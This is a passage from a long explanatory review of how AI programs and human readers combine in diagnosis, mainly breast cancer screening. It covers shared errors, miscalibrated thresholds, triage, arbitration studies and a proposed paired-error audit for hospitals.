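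In Shi and colleagues' study, AI help seems to have made raters less accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. In another version, Gemini split each question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Raters with this help were right on 21.8% of the questions that Gemini got wrong, compared with 36.2% without it. Overall accuracy was about the same (61.7% and 64.5%, against 62.5% without help), so reporting only that would have hidden the difference. There is no evidence that the researchers assigned raters to these conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that seeing a machine's output can itself make people more likely to fail on the same cases as the machine.

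In the May study, splitting questions into parts produced no correct answers on 17 questions about deception. Given a chat in which an assistant gave gardening advice, the model would generate subtasks about gardening but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

### Mammograms that are hard for both

The evidence on radiologists is more limited but suggests the same conclusion. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 cancers from an Australian screening programme. In every case, two radiologists had called an earlier mammogram normal. Experienced radiologists reviewed those earlier mammograms and judged that the original readers had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of cases.

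Jiang and colleagues then tested two AI models. The models detected 83% and 80% of the cancers that the radiologists had missed, compared with 90% and 87% of those they had not missed. This means the models failed about 1.6 times as often on the missed cancers. If the models' errors were unrelated to the radiologists' errors, the detection rates would be about the same in both groups. The models also did worse on cancers that two radiologists outlined in noticeably different places.

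Even so, the models detected about four in five of the missed cancers, so the overlap was only partial. These detection rates may be too high, because the researchers tuned the models on cancers from the same collection, and half the cases in the dataset were cancers. The researchers also didn't count a cancer as missed if experts couldn't see it on the earlier image even in hindsight. A program would probably have called most of those images normal too, so the overlap in ordinary screening is likely to be larger.

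In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) started from 1,829 mammography examinations and ended up with 26 cancers on which a commercial AI program and human readers disagreed. The program had missed 15 of them and the human readers had missed the other 11. The cancers the program missed were smaller, with a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the humans missed. Fourteen radiologists who reread the images also reported more calcium deposits in the cancers that humans had missed, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

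The size difference suggests that the program has some weaknesses of its own, which a radiologist could cover. It doesn't show how often the program and a radiologist miss the same cancer, because van Winkel and colleagues selected only cases where the two disagreed. They also counted a cancer as missed by humans if any human reader missed it, even if others caught it.

### An audit before adoption

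A hospital can't assume that figures from Australian mammograms or online quizzes apply to its own staff and patients. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* therefore proposes that each hospital run a paired-error audit before it adopts a language model for diagnosis.

A clinician first records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both against a reference standard it chose in advance. It then sorts every case into one of the four cells. For each kind of patient, it reports the correlation and the double-fault rate, the share of cases that both got wrong. The hospital then repeats the audit with clinicians who can see the model's output, because the first round shows which errors clinicians could correct but not whether they will. If the shared errors cluster in certain kinds of case, the hospital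 can avoid using the model for those cases.

In the paper's worked example, the hospital audits 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong on 80 cases, only the model is wrong on 60, and both are wrong on 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 7, so the observed number is 2.1 times the number expected by chance. The paper suggests that a hospital might refuse a model if this ratio exceeds 1.2, with a stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm.

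The ratio can give a different impression from the other measures, as a comparison of three pairs shows.

| Pair | Both wrong | Expected by chance | Ratio | Correlation | Person right overall | Person right when machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and program, our 100 cancers | 12% | 4% | 3.0 | 0.50 | 80% | 40% |
| Clinician and model, audit example | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.1 | 0.10 | 90.5% | 80% |
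| Three raters and Sonnet | 22% | 13% | 1.7 | 0.39 | 62.5% | 37% |

The clinician catches four in five of the model's errors, while the online raters catch little more than a third of Sonnet's, even though the clinician and the model have the worse ratio. The ratio can go higher when errors are rare. It can't exceed 2 if each reader is wrong half the time, but it can reach 20 if each is wrong 5% of the time. A hospital would probably do better to look first at the double-fault rate and at how often the clinician is right when the model is wrong.

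A limit of 1.2 is also very hard to check. According to the paper, at the example's error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A pair passes only if the whole confidence interval lies below the limit, which in an audit of 1,000 cases means about 2 shared errors or fewer when chance alone would produce 7. Few hospitals will have 20,000 cases with verified diagnoses. For serious harms that occur in about 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 would contain only about 10.

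So far, this is only a proposal. The paper calls its framework conceptual, includes no measurements from a live workflow, and identifies no published four-cell table for unaided clinicians and a language model on a hospital's own cases. Keeping an audit current would also be difficult, since an updated model may make fewer errors overall but more on the cases that clinicians also get wrong.

### Adding more AI readers

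Models tend to share more errors with one another than with people, so adding a second or third program may do little to cover the blind spots that the first shares with a radiologist. In the October study, the correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and models. Always picking the better of two answers would have scored 74.9% on the test questions with the two models, and 78.1% to 79.1% with a model and the raters. The raters were less accurate than Gemini overall, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* reports that Zöller and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine. On 2,133 written patient cases, physicians and language models differed more in their errors than the models did from one another.

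All three language models disagreed with the human reference on 3.8% of the sampled grant descriptions in Koomullil's study. If their errors were independent, this would have happened on only 0.2%. The 0.2% figure implies that a typical model was wrong on about one text in eight. When one model was wrong, the other two were also wrong about 30% of the time, compared with less than 2% if errors were independent. Some of this overlap may come from ambiguous texts or mistakes in the reference, which would make all three models look wrong together. Either way, an office that treated a unanimous vote as near-certain proof would be overconfident.

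A standard formula gives a rough idea of how little extra models can add. If n readers are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation ρ, averaging their judgements reduces random error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent readers would. At a correlation of 0.6, three models are worth about 1.4 independent ones and ten are worth about 1.6. However many the clinic adds, it never gets beyond 1.67.

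Using programs from different developers may lower the correlation, but it won't necessarily bring it near zero. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, written by separate programmers to do the same job, on a million inputs each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had explained the year before that this happens because some cases are harder than others, which is also why errors coincide on mammograms.

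## What does a miscalibrated machine do to each arrangement?

So far, the program in our example has worked as the clinic expected, flagging 80% of cancers and 5% of healthy women. It could fail to do so in four ways. Its threshold may be too low, so that it flags too many women, or too high, so that it flags too few. Its scores may rank the women correctly but misstate their probability of cancer. Or it may be wrong in opposite directions for two groups of women, so that the average looks right.

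### Two curves and a threshold

The damage from a wrong threshold depends on how many women score close to it. Statisticians usually assume, as Mastrianni and colleagues did, that scores follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves, one for healthy women and one for women with cancer. If the curves are equally wide and scores are measured in standard deviations above the healthy average, a threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of healthy women. For that threshold to flag 80% of cancers, the cancer curve must be centred at 2.49, which gives an AUC of 0.96.

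Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. At a threshold t, the program's error rates are

share of positives missed = Φ(t − 2.49)

share of negatives flagged = 1 − Φ(t)

Setting the threshold half a standard deviation too high, at 2.14, makes the program miss 37 of the 100 cancers instead of 20 and reduces its false alarms from 495 to 158. Setting it half a standard deviation too low reduces the missed cancers to 9 but increases the false alarms to 1,249.

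As the threshold falls, each extra cancer the program finds comes with more false alarms. Lowering the threshold from strict to intended finds 17 more cancers, with about 20 more false alarms for each. Lowering it from intended to lenient finds another 11, with about 68 more for each. Dutch radiologists face the same diminishing returns, according to *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*. They flag 2.26% of women. Flagging one percentage point fewer would miss 0.65 more cancers per 1,000 women, while flagging one point more would find at most 0.29 more.

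A threshold can realistically be off by half a standard deviation. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) set the thresholds of three programs on one group of Swedish mammograms and applied them to a group that didn't match. When thresholds set on images from Philips machines were used on images from GE machines, cancer detection fell by 13% to 33%, depending on the program, and the false-positive rate fell by 39% to 78%. In our model, a threshold half a standard deviation too strict lowers them by 21% and 68%. The opposite mistake raised detection by 11% to 33% and false positives by 63% to 442%, compared with 14% and 152% in our model.

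The direction of the error can be hard to guess. Schurz and colleagues found that a threshold set only on women with low breast density was too lenient for the whole population, and so was one set only on women with high density.

### Scores that misstate the probability

Some programs give each woman a probability of cancer, and a clinic can recall everyone above a certain risk. In our model, a woman who scores at the intended threshold has a 2.7% chance of cancer. If the program overstates the risk, women whose true risk is lower will also reach 2.7%, just as if the clinic had lowered the threshold. Overstating everyone's odds by a factor of 3.5 has the same effect as setting the threshold half a standard deviation too low.

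A program can start to overstate risk without any change in its software or in the images, simply because the disease is rarer where the clinic uses it. The chance that a woman has cancer depends on how suspicious her mammogram looks and on how common cancer is among women like her. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives a correction for this, which in terms of odds is

correct odds = stated odds × (odds of cancer in the new population / odds of cancer in the old one)

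Suppose developers calibrated a program on a collection in which half the mammograms showed cancer, so the odds of cancer were 1 to 1. In a clinic where 1% of women have cancer, the odds are 1 to 99. When the program gives a woman there a 99% chance of cancer, the stated odds are 99 to 1, but the correct odds are 1 to 1, so her actual chance is 50%. If the clinic used the stated probabilities without correcting them and recalled everyone above 2.7%, it would recall about 58% of its healthy women, even though the program's AUC would still be 0.96.

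The correction assumes that cancers and healthy breasts look the same in both places and only the mix has changed. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar adjustment on 30 medical image tasks by varying the mix artificially. Without the adjustment, calibration generally worsened as the mix moved away from the developers' mix, and thresholds tuned on the old mix did not carry over to the new one. Recalibrating with an estimate of the new prevalence cut the expected cost of errors by an average of 25%. Few researchers seem to do this, as only one of 53 recent papers that used the same data explicitly mentioned recalibration.

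How bad can overstated risks be? Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, explains a test based on net benefit, a standard measure of whether a prediction tool does more good than harm. A clinic that recalls women at a 2.7% risk is implicitly treating one miss as about as bad as 36 false alarms, since 97.3 / 2.7 is 36. For a threshold probability p,

net benefit = (cancers flagged − healthy women flagged × p / (1 − p)) / number of women

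This is positive only if the share of flagged women who have cancer exceeds p. Our overstating program flags nearly all of the 100 cancers along with about 5,750 healthy women, so only 1.7% of the women it flags have cancer. That is below 2.7%, so the clinic would do better, by its own values, to recall nobody.

Understating risk can't do as much harm here. Hoessly shows that a tool is worse than recalling everyone only if the risk among the women it doesn't recall is above the threshold. In our clinic the threshold is 2.7%, and the average risk for all women is 1%. A program that understates risk would find fewer cancers, but using it would still be better than recalling everyone.

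### A correct average over two wrong groups

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that calibration guarantees only an average over a whole population. Suppose our clinic sees 5,000 women with dense breasts and 5,000 without, and each group has 50 cancers. In the dense group, the program's scores run low, as if the threshold were half a standard deviation too strict, and it flags 1.6% of the healthy women. In the other group, the scores run high, and it flags 8.4%. A manager who checks the overall rate among healthy women finds the 5% the clinic expected.

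The program now misses 25 cancers rather than 20. Misses rise from 10 to 18 among women with dense breasts and fall from 10 to 7 among the others, who also face about two-thirds more false alarms.

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) describes a single model trained on real hospital patients, without data on which of them had hypoxia (too little oxygen) at or before admission. The model's calibration was much worse for those with hypoxia. At some thresholds, using the model for them had a lower net benefit than not using it. A more cautious threshold, chosen to allow for the miscalibration, effectively removed the harm.

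Checking a few obvious groups may not be enough, because the program could be miscalibrated for a group nobody thought to define. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) therefore proposed multicalibration, which requires a program to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection. In the most demanding version, the collection contains every group a computer could feasibly pick out from the data.

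If a program ranks cases less accurately in one group, recalibration can't fix that. Mastrianni and colleagues analysed Swedish data in which a program's AUC fell from 0.95 for the least dense breasts to 0.86 for the densest.

### A wrong threshold under the two rules

We now pair the program again with the radiologist, who misses 20 cancers and wrongly flags 495 healthy women, and assume that their errors are independent.

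| | Half a standard deviation too strict | As intended | Half a standard deviation too lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone: misses | 37 | 20 | 9 |
| Program alone: false alarms | 158 | 495 | 1,249 |
| Either flags: misses | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Either flags: false alarms | 645 | 965 | 1,681 |
| Both flag: misses | 49 | 36 | 27 |
| Both flag: false alarms | 8 | 25 | 62 |

The either-flags rule protects well against a program that is too strict. Of the 17 cancers that the program no longer flags, the radiologist finds all but about 3. But the rule gives almost no protection against a program that is too lenient, and 716 of the 754 extra false alarms lead to a recall.

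Under the both-flag rule, the radiologist instead blocks all but about 38 of a lenient program's extra false alarms. When the program is too strict, though, the clinic misses 13 of the 17 cancers, because the radiologist flags those women but the program does not.

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, a threshold that is half a standard deviation too strict barely changes the total harm from errors under the either-flags rule, raising it from 1,365 to 1,378 (in units of one false alarm). Under the both-flag rule, it raises the harm by more than a third, from 3,625 to 4,938.

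The intended threshold may itself be wrong for the arrangement. Suppose that the clinic chose it by studying the program alone, and stopped at the point where one more cancer was just worth the extra false alarms. Under the either-flags rule, a flag on a cancer helps only if the radiologist missed it, which happens 20% of the time. A flag on a healthy woman does harm unless the radiologist had wrongly flagged her too, so it does harm 95% of the time. Under the both-flag rule, these figures are 80% and 5%. In the two-curve model, the best threshold therefore moves by

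either flags: ln(0.95 / 0.20) / 2.49 = 0.6 standard deviations up

both flag: ln(0.05 / 0.80) / 2.49 = 1.1 standard deviations down

Both of these are larger than the error in our table. So a clinic that copies its threshold from an evaluation of the program reading alone could make a bigger mistake than a clinic that sets its threshold using images from the wrong manufacturer.

### The worst that the program can do

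In the extreme case, the program breaks down and flags either nobody or everybody.

| | Either flags: misses | Either flags: false alarms | Both flag: misses | Both flag: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags nobody | 20 | 495 | 100 | 0 |
| Program flags everybody | 0 | 9,900 | 20 | 495 |

Under the either-flags rule, the clinic can never miss more cancers than the radiologist would alone, however bad the program is, but the program can cause it to recall every healthy woman. Under the both-flag rule, the clinic can never raise more false alarms than the radiologist would alone, but the program can cause it to miss every cancer that the radiologist finds. These limits hold whatever the correlation between the readers' errors, and they don't depend on normal curves.

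These worst cases depend on the radiologist reading as before. A radiologist who trusts the program to catch anything they overlook may read faster and miss 30 cancers instead of 20, which raises the worst case under the either-flags rule to 30. In the Aberdeen study, de Vries and colleagues guarded against this by hiding the program's output until the human readers had decided. The program also could not cancel a recall, so if it had failed without anyone noticing, the women would still have had ordinary double reading.

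Too many false alarms are easy to notice. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a program at first flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at another, and the researchers reset its threshold after about two weeks. But a program that vetoes too many cases reduces recalls and work, which may look like success until the missed cancers appear.

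Sossavi and colleagues found a spread in recall rates that is consistent with this. In the triage studies, recalls fell by 11% on average. In studies where the AI acted as an independent reader, the change ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise, depending on how often the AI and the humans disagreed and how the screening programme handled those disagreements.

The other arrangements limit the program's errors less. Under deferral, an overconfident program can cause both misses and false alarms that nobody corrects. With a human on the loop, the limit depends on how many cases the supervisor has time to check. In advisory reading, it depends on how far the person follows the program.

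### Rule-out triage gives the program a veto

Rule-out triage works as a both-flag rule, except that clinics set the program's threshold much lower, so that it closes only the safest-looking cases.

Suppose the clinic chooses a cut-off that sends 40% of healthy women to a radiologist. In the two-curve model, the program then closes 1.3 of the 100 cancer cases. If the cut-off is half a standard deviation stricter, it closes 4.2.

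| | Too strict | As intended | Too lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women whose images people read | 23% | 40% | 60% |
| Cases that people read | 2,330 | 4,059 | 6,014 |
| Cancers closed unread | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Cancers missed in total | 23.3 | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| False alarms | 112 | 198 | 296 |

Total misses rise by less than the number of cancers cleared without being read, because a radiologist would have missed some of those cancers anyway. Even so, the strict cut-off more than triples the number of women with cancer who get an all-clear without anyone looking at their images, while cutting the radiologists' workload by another 43%.

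Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, explain why it is hard to judge a trade of sensitivity for specificity. Researchers usually simulate triage by applying a program to mammograms that radiologists have already read. In these simulations, sensitivity can only fall or stay the same and specificity can only rise or stay the same, so no one can tell from those two figures alone whether triage helps.

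They therefore weighted the errors, using an earlier estimate that American radiologists act as if a miss were 162 times as bad as a false alarm. In our example, the weighted total of errors is 3,735 with the radiologist alone and 3,603 with triage at the intended cut-off, a small improvement. At the strict cut-off, the total is 3,890, so a miscalibration of half a standard deviation is enough to make triage worse than the radiologist alone (leaving aside the value of the time saved).

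Fan and colleagues found no significant improvement in either of the two real datasets they examined. One came from Norway, where researchers had simulated triage on 122,969 mammograms. Ordinary double reading recalled 320 women per 10,000 and found 61 cancers.

| Share of cases closed by the program | Recalls per 10,000 | Cancers found per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 61 |
| 30% | 260 | 60 |
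| 50% | 210 | 58 |
| 70% | 120 | 53 |

As expected from the two curves, closing the first cases misses fewer cancers per recall avoided than closing later ones. Closing the first 30% of cases spared about 59 healthy women a recall for each additional cancer missed. Going from 50% to 70% spared about 17. These ratios are rough because the published rates are rounded.

A strict cut-off also does more harm when the program ranks cases poorly. Mastrianni and colleagues applied a rather weak program (AUC 0.79) to images from Emory University. The radiologists' sensitivity was 76% without triage, 70% when the program closed half of the cancer-free cases, and 62% when it closed 70% of them. With a better program (AUC 0.91) on Swedish mammograms, closing half of the cancer-free cases reduced sensitivity by at most 0.2 percentage points in any breast-density group.

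These simulations all assume that radiologists judge the remaining cases as they did before. Mastrianni and colleagues doubt this, because people change their thresholds when a disease becomes more common among the cases they see. In our example, 1% of all women have cancer, but triage raises the share to 2.4% among the cases that reach a radiologist, and to 4.1% at the strict cut-off. Radiologists who noticed might flag cases more readily, which would find some cancers they would otherwise miss but also raise more false alarms.

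### When the program also shares the radiologist's errors

Suppose the clinic uses the either-flags rule and the readers' misses have a correlation of 0.5 at the intended threshold, as in our earlier calculations. To see what happens at other thresholds, we assume the radiologist's impressions of the cancers also follow a normal curve. The correlation between the two readers' scores must then be about 0.75. This is higher than the 0.40 to 0.67 that Mastrianni and colleagues measured in three datasets, though they caution that some of those figures are rough because the human ratings were coarse.

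The table shows how many cancers the program adds to the 80 that the radiologist finds alone.

| | Half a standard deviation too strict | As intended | Half a standard deviation too lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 12.7 | 16 | 18.2 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 13.2 |

When the threshold is too strict, the clinic loses about a fifth of the program's contribution if the errors are independent and more than half if they are correlated. A program that shares the radiologist's errors adds mostly cancers that were hard for both to detect. It flags many of these by only a small margin, so they are the first to be missed when the threshold rises. The clinic then misses 17 cancers, only slightly fewer than the 20 it would miss with no program, while still recalling many more healthy women.

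Correlated misses also change the benefit of a lenient threshold. If the false alarms are independent, the lenient threshold adds 716 of them whether or not the misses are correlated. It finds 2.2 extra cancers if the misses are independent, at about 325 false alarms each, and 5.2 if they are correlated, at about 137 each. A clinic whose program tends to miss the same cancers as its radiologists therefore has a stronger reason to choose a lenient threshold, if it can handle the extra recalls.

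Under the both-flag rule, correlation makes little difference to the damage from a strict threshold, which causes 12 extra misses rather than 13.

In the same model, the results of a paired-error audit at one threshold don't hold at another. At the intended threshold, the radiologist finds 40% of the cancers that the program misses. This rises to 55% at the strict threshold, because the program now misses many easier cancers, and falls to 25% at the lenient one. The strict program contributes least, although this figure alone could make it look like the best partner for the radiologist.

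### One program at two thresholds

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023) provides a test of the model. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues ran a commercial program on 257,671 mammograms taken in a Danish region between 2014 and 2018, and followed the women for up to two years to find cancers that screening had missed. The study was retrospective, so the program did not affect anyone's care.

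The program gives each examination a score from 0 to 10 but had no built-in threshold for recall, so Elhakim and colleagues chose two. At 9.57, the program had the same sensitivity as the first human reader, and at 9.71 it had the same specificity. They then simulated replacing the first reader with the program, keeping the second reader's original decision and sending any disagreement to arbitration.

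| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share recalled | Share sent to arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 63.7% | 97.8% | 2.7% | – |
| Program alone, threshold 9.57 | 63.7% | 96.5% | 4.0% | – |
| Program alone, threshold 9.71 | 58.6% | 97.8% | 2.7% | – |
| Two human readers with arbitration | 73.9% | 97.9% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Program and second reader, threshold 9.57 | 76.2% | 97.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
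| Program and second reader, threshold 9.71 | 74.6% | 97.9% | 2.7% | 4.0% |

The program reading alone found 104 fewer cancers and recalled about 3,400 fewer women when its threshold was only 0.14 higher on its scale.

We can test our two curves by fitting them to the results at 9.57 and using them to predict the results at 9.71. The change in specificity implies that the threshold moved by 0.2 standard deviations. The model then predicts a sensitivity of about 56%, but the observed figure was 58.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56.5% to 60.8%. The model correctly predicts a fall in sensitivity but exaggerates it, giving nearly 8 percentage points when the real fall was 5. A likely reason is that cancers vary more than healthy breasts, so their curve should be wider and fewer of them lie near the threshold. If the same correction applied to our example, a threshold half a standard deviation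 too strict would make the program miss about 30 cancers rather than 37. Our tables therefore probably overstate the losses from strict thresholds somewhat.

The choice of threshold affected the women much less when there was a second reader and arbitration. Using 9.57 instead of 9.71 led to 33 more detected cancers and about 1,650 more recalls, compared with 104 more cancers and roughly twice as many extra recalls when the program read alone. It also sent nearly 3,000 more cases to arbitration. Arbitration turns part of a threshold error into extra work for an experienced radiologist, a safeguard that the either-flags and both-flag rules lack.

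This part of the result is less certain. When the program and the second reader disagreed in a case that had never gone to arbitration, Elhakim and colleagues had to simulate the arbitrator's decision by matching the real arbitrators' accuracy. The real arbitrators had never seen the program's flags and might have treated them differently from a colleague's. The researchers also chose both thresholds on the test mammograms, so another region using 9.57 or 9.71 might not get the same error rates.

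At 9.57, the program matched the first reader's sensitivity but found a different mix of cancers. Each found 1,301 of the 2,041, but the program found 100 fewer of those that screening had originally detected and 100 more of those that appeared later. Some of this difference comes from the method. Women had a biopsy only if human readers recalled them, which favours the humans, and the program got credit for flagging a woman who later developed cancer even if it had marked the wrong spot.

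The same threshold can also have different effects depending on which person the program replaces. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, researchers used one threshold to simulate replacing either reader. The second readers were more experienced and accurate than the first, so the researchers expected the program to find fewer cancers in the second reader's place. A screening service that moves the program from one position to the other should therefore choose its threshold again, even if the program and the women screened stay the same.

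## What happens to the cases on which the readers disagree?

Under the either-flags and both-flag rules, nobody looks again at a mammogram on which the readers disagree. Most double-reading services instead send it to an arbiter, which may be a third reader, a pair of senior readers or a consensus meeting, and the arbiter's decision is final. If a program replaces one reader, the arbiter also decides what happens to women whom only the program flagged.

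### What an arbiter adds

Take a centre that arbitrates only disagreements. If both readers clear a woman, she gets an all-clear, and if both flag her, the centre recalls her. If only one flags her, the arbiter examines the images, usually with her earlier mammograms and the readers' notes, and either upholds the flag or dismisses it. So the centre finds a cancer if both readers flagged it, or if one did and the arbiter agreed:

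final sensitivity = B + D × u

Arbitration finds a share B + uD of cancers, where B is the share that both readers flag, D is the share that exactly one flags, and u is the share of those disputed cancers that the arbiter upholds. The same formula, applied to healthy women, gives the false-alarm rate. An arbiter who upholds every disputed flag reproduces the either-flags rule, and one who upholds none reproduces the both-flag rule. Arbitration can therefore never find more cancers than the either-flags rule or raise fewer false alarms than the both-flag rule.

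In our example with a correlation of 0.5, both readers flag 72 of the 100 cancers and they disagree about 16. They both flag 260 healthy women and disagree about 470. If the arbiter is as accurate on these disputed cases as a reader is on ordinary ones, the arbiter will uphold the flag for 80% of the disputed cancers and 5% of the disputed healthy women. The clinic would then miss 15 cancers and raise 283 false alarms, compared with 20 and 495 for one reader.

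That is too optimistic, because the easy cases never reach the arbiter. We earlier produced the same overlap in missed cancers by supposing that a third of the cancers are hard, and that each reader misses 60% of the hard ones and none of the others. The readers then disagree only about hard cancers, so all 16 disputed cancers are hard, and an arbiter as skilled as the readers would find only 40% of them. We can produce the overlap in false alarms in a similar way, by supposing that about one healthy woman in ten has a suspicious-looking mammogram and that each reader flags 52.5% of those women and nobody else. All 470 disputed women belong to this group, so the same arbiter would wrongly uphold 52.5% of the flags.

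| Who settles the 486 disputes | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: one reader alone | 20 | 495 |
| Nobody: either flags | 12 | 730 |
| Nobody: both flag | 28 | 260 |
| Arbiter with a reader's usual accuracy | 15 | 283 |
| Arbiter of ordinary skill, facing hard cases | 22 | 507 |
| Arbiter with the accuracy measured in Denmark | 13 | 483 |

If an ordinary third reader settles the disagreements, the clinic does slightly worse than it would with one reader working alone. When most readers get a case wrong, a majority vote of three is wrong more often than a single reader. Arbitration helps only if the arbiter has some advantage, such as more experience, more time, or access to the earlier mammograms or the readers' marks.

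Real arbiters do seem to have an advantage over the ordinary reader in our example. In the Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, first readers had a sensitivity of 63.5% and a specificity of 97.7%. Arbiters, who saw only flagged mammograms, had a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 52.5%. Our example gives an ordinary reader a similar specificity, 47.5%, but a sensitivity of only 40%. The arbiters' sensitivity is probably somewhat inflated, because the women they cleared had no biopsy that could have revealed a missed cancer.

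### Fifty thousand women in London

In most studies of AI as a second reader, researchers have had to guess what arbiters would do, but Warren and colleagues had readers arbitrate the cases. They selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres and analysed 45,602, excluding the others mainly because the program could not process their images. They paired the first reader's original decision for each woman with either the original second reader's decision or that of a Google program. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. The study did not affect the women's care.

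The pairs looked at the current and earlier mammograms before they saw the first reader's notes. When the program was the second reader, they also saw boxes around the areas it had marked as suspicious. They did not see its scores, so an area that barely reached the threshold looked the same as one that scored far above it.

The table shows how many cancers at least one reader flagged and how many of those still led to a recall after arbitration. Both numbers were calculated from the published percentages.

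| When the cancer was diagnosed | Cancers | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled | Human and program: flagged | Human and program: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screenings | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Arbitration lowered sensitivity from 65.4% to 49.2% when the program was the second reader, and from 55.7% to 48.0% when both readers were human. It raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8% with the program and from 91.3% to 96.5% without it. After arbitration, sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher with the program (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). This met the study's test for being no worse than two humans, which allowed a shortfall of up to 5 points.

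Both final sensitivities are below 50% mainly because of the 39-month follow-up. Only 352 of the 723 women had their cancer diagnosed at the screening under study, so a service that found all of those cancers and no others would have a sensitivity of 48.7%. Some of the other 371 cancers may have been invisible or not yet present at that screening.

The program halved the number of ordinary human readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the first centre, which arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the second, which already had many more because it arbitrates every recall. Warren and colleagues estimated that the program would cut reading time by 40% if an arbitration took as long as five ordinary readings, but their published counts come to about 34% on that assumption. The program could not read 8.7% of the selected women's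 mammograms, which two people would still have to read.

Arbitrating every recall changes the formula, because the arbiter can now dismiss cancers that both readers flagged. Pairs of human readers at the second centre dismissed 18 of the 183 cancers diagnosed at that screening, compared with 8 of 169 at the first. But specificity was about the same at both centres, at 96.6% and 96.4%. Readers at the second centre had flagged more healthy women in the first place, which Warren and colleagues attribute to the arbitration rule. A reader who knows that colleagues will check every recall can probably flag more freely.

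The original screening process had recalled all 26 women whose cancers the pairs dismissed. New arbiters who repeated a purely human process on the same images therefore missed 7% of the cancers it had found the first time.

### The overruled cancers

Before arbitration, the arrangement that included the program had flagged 70 more cancers than the two human readers; afterwards, it was ahead by 9. The arbiters overruled the program on 93 cancers that it had flagged. The original screening had found 13 of these, 28 appeared between screenings, and 52 were found at the next round.

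For 84 of the 93 cases, experts had recorded where the cancer was. In 36 of these, the program correctly flagged the woman but put its boxes around healthy tissue, so it was reasonable for the arbiters to dismiss them. If the arbiters had recalled the woman anyway, further tests might have found the cancer or concentrated on the wrong spot.

In another 24 cases, the program had boxed only the cancer. In 20 more, it had boxed the cancer and at least one harmless area, and in the last 4, the woman had more than one cancer and the program had located only one. Strigini and colleagues distinguish detection from classification. A correct box solves detection by showing the arbiter where to look, but the arbiter still has to judge whether the spot is cancer. In the 24 cases where the program had boxed only the cancer, the arbiters looked at the right spot and judged it harmless.

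Earlier mammograms may have misled the arbiters. About three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all the women in arbitrations that involved the program. When one of the 93 had an earlier mammogram, the arbiters reported about two-thirds of the time that it had changed their decision. The program doesn't use earlier images, so the arbiters had a good reason to trust their own view over its flag. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged.

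One interpretation of these results is that arbitration works as intended. The arbiters correctly overruled the program on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged, and without them the centres would have recalled about one woman in eight. Another is that arbitration causes a clinic to miss the cancers it bought the program to find, which are those that people don't notice.

The share of flagged women whom the arbiters went on to recall helps to decide between them.

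| Flagged women | Two humans | Human and program |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer diagnosed at this screening | 93% | 93% |
| Cancer diagnosed later | 41% | 25% |
| Healthy | 40% | 27% |

The arbiters were very good at telling the first group from healthy women. But they recalled women with later cancers at about the same rate as healthy women, whether or not a program was involved, so for these cancers they did about as well as recalling flagged women at random. The numbers are small (51 later cancers with two human readers and 124 with a human and a program), but both interpretations seem partly right. Arbiters dismiss cases that don't look like cancer to an experienced radiologist, which include most false alarms and also most of the cancers that only the program flagged.

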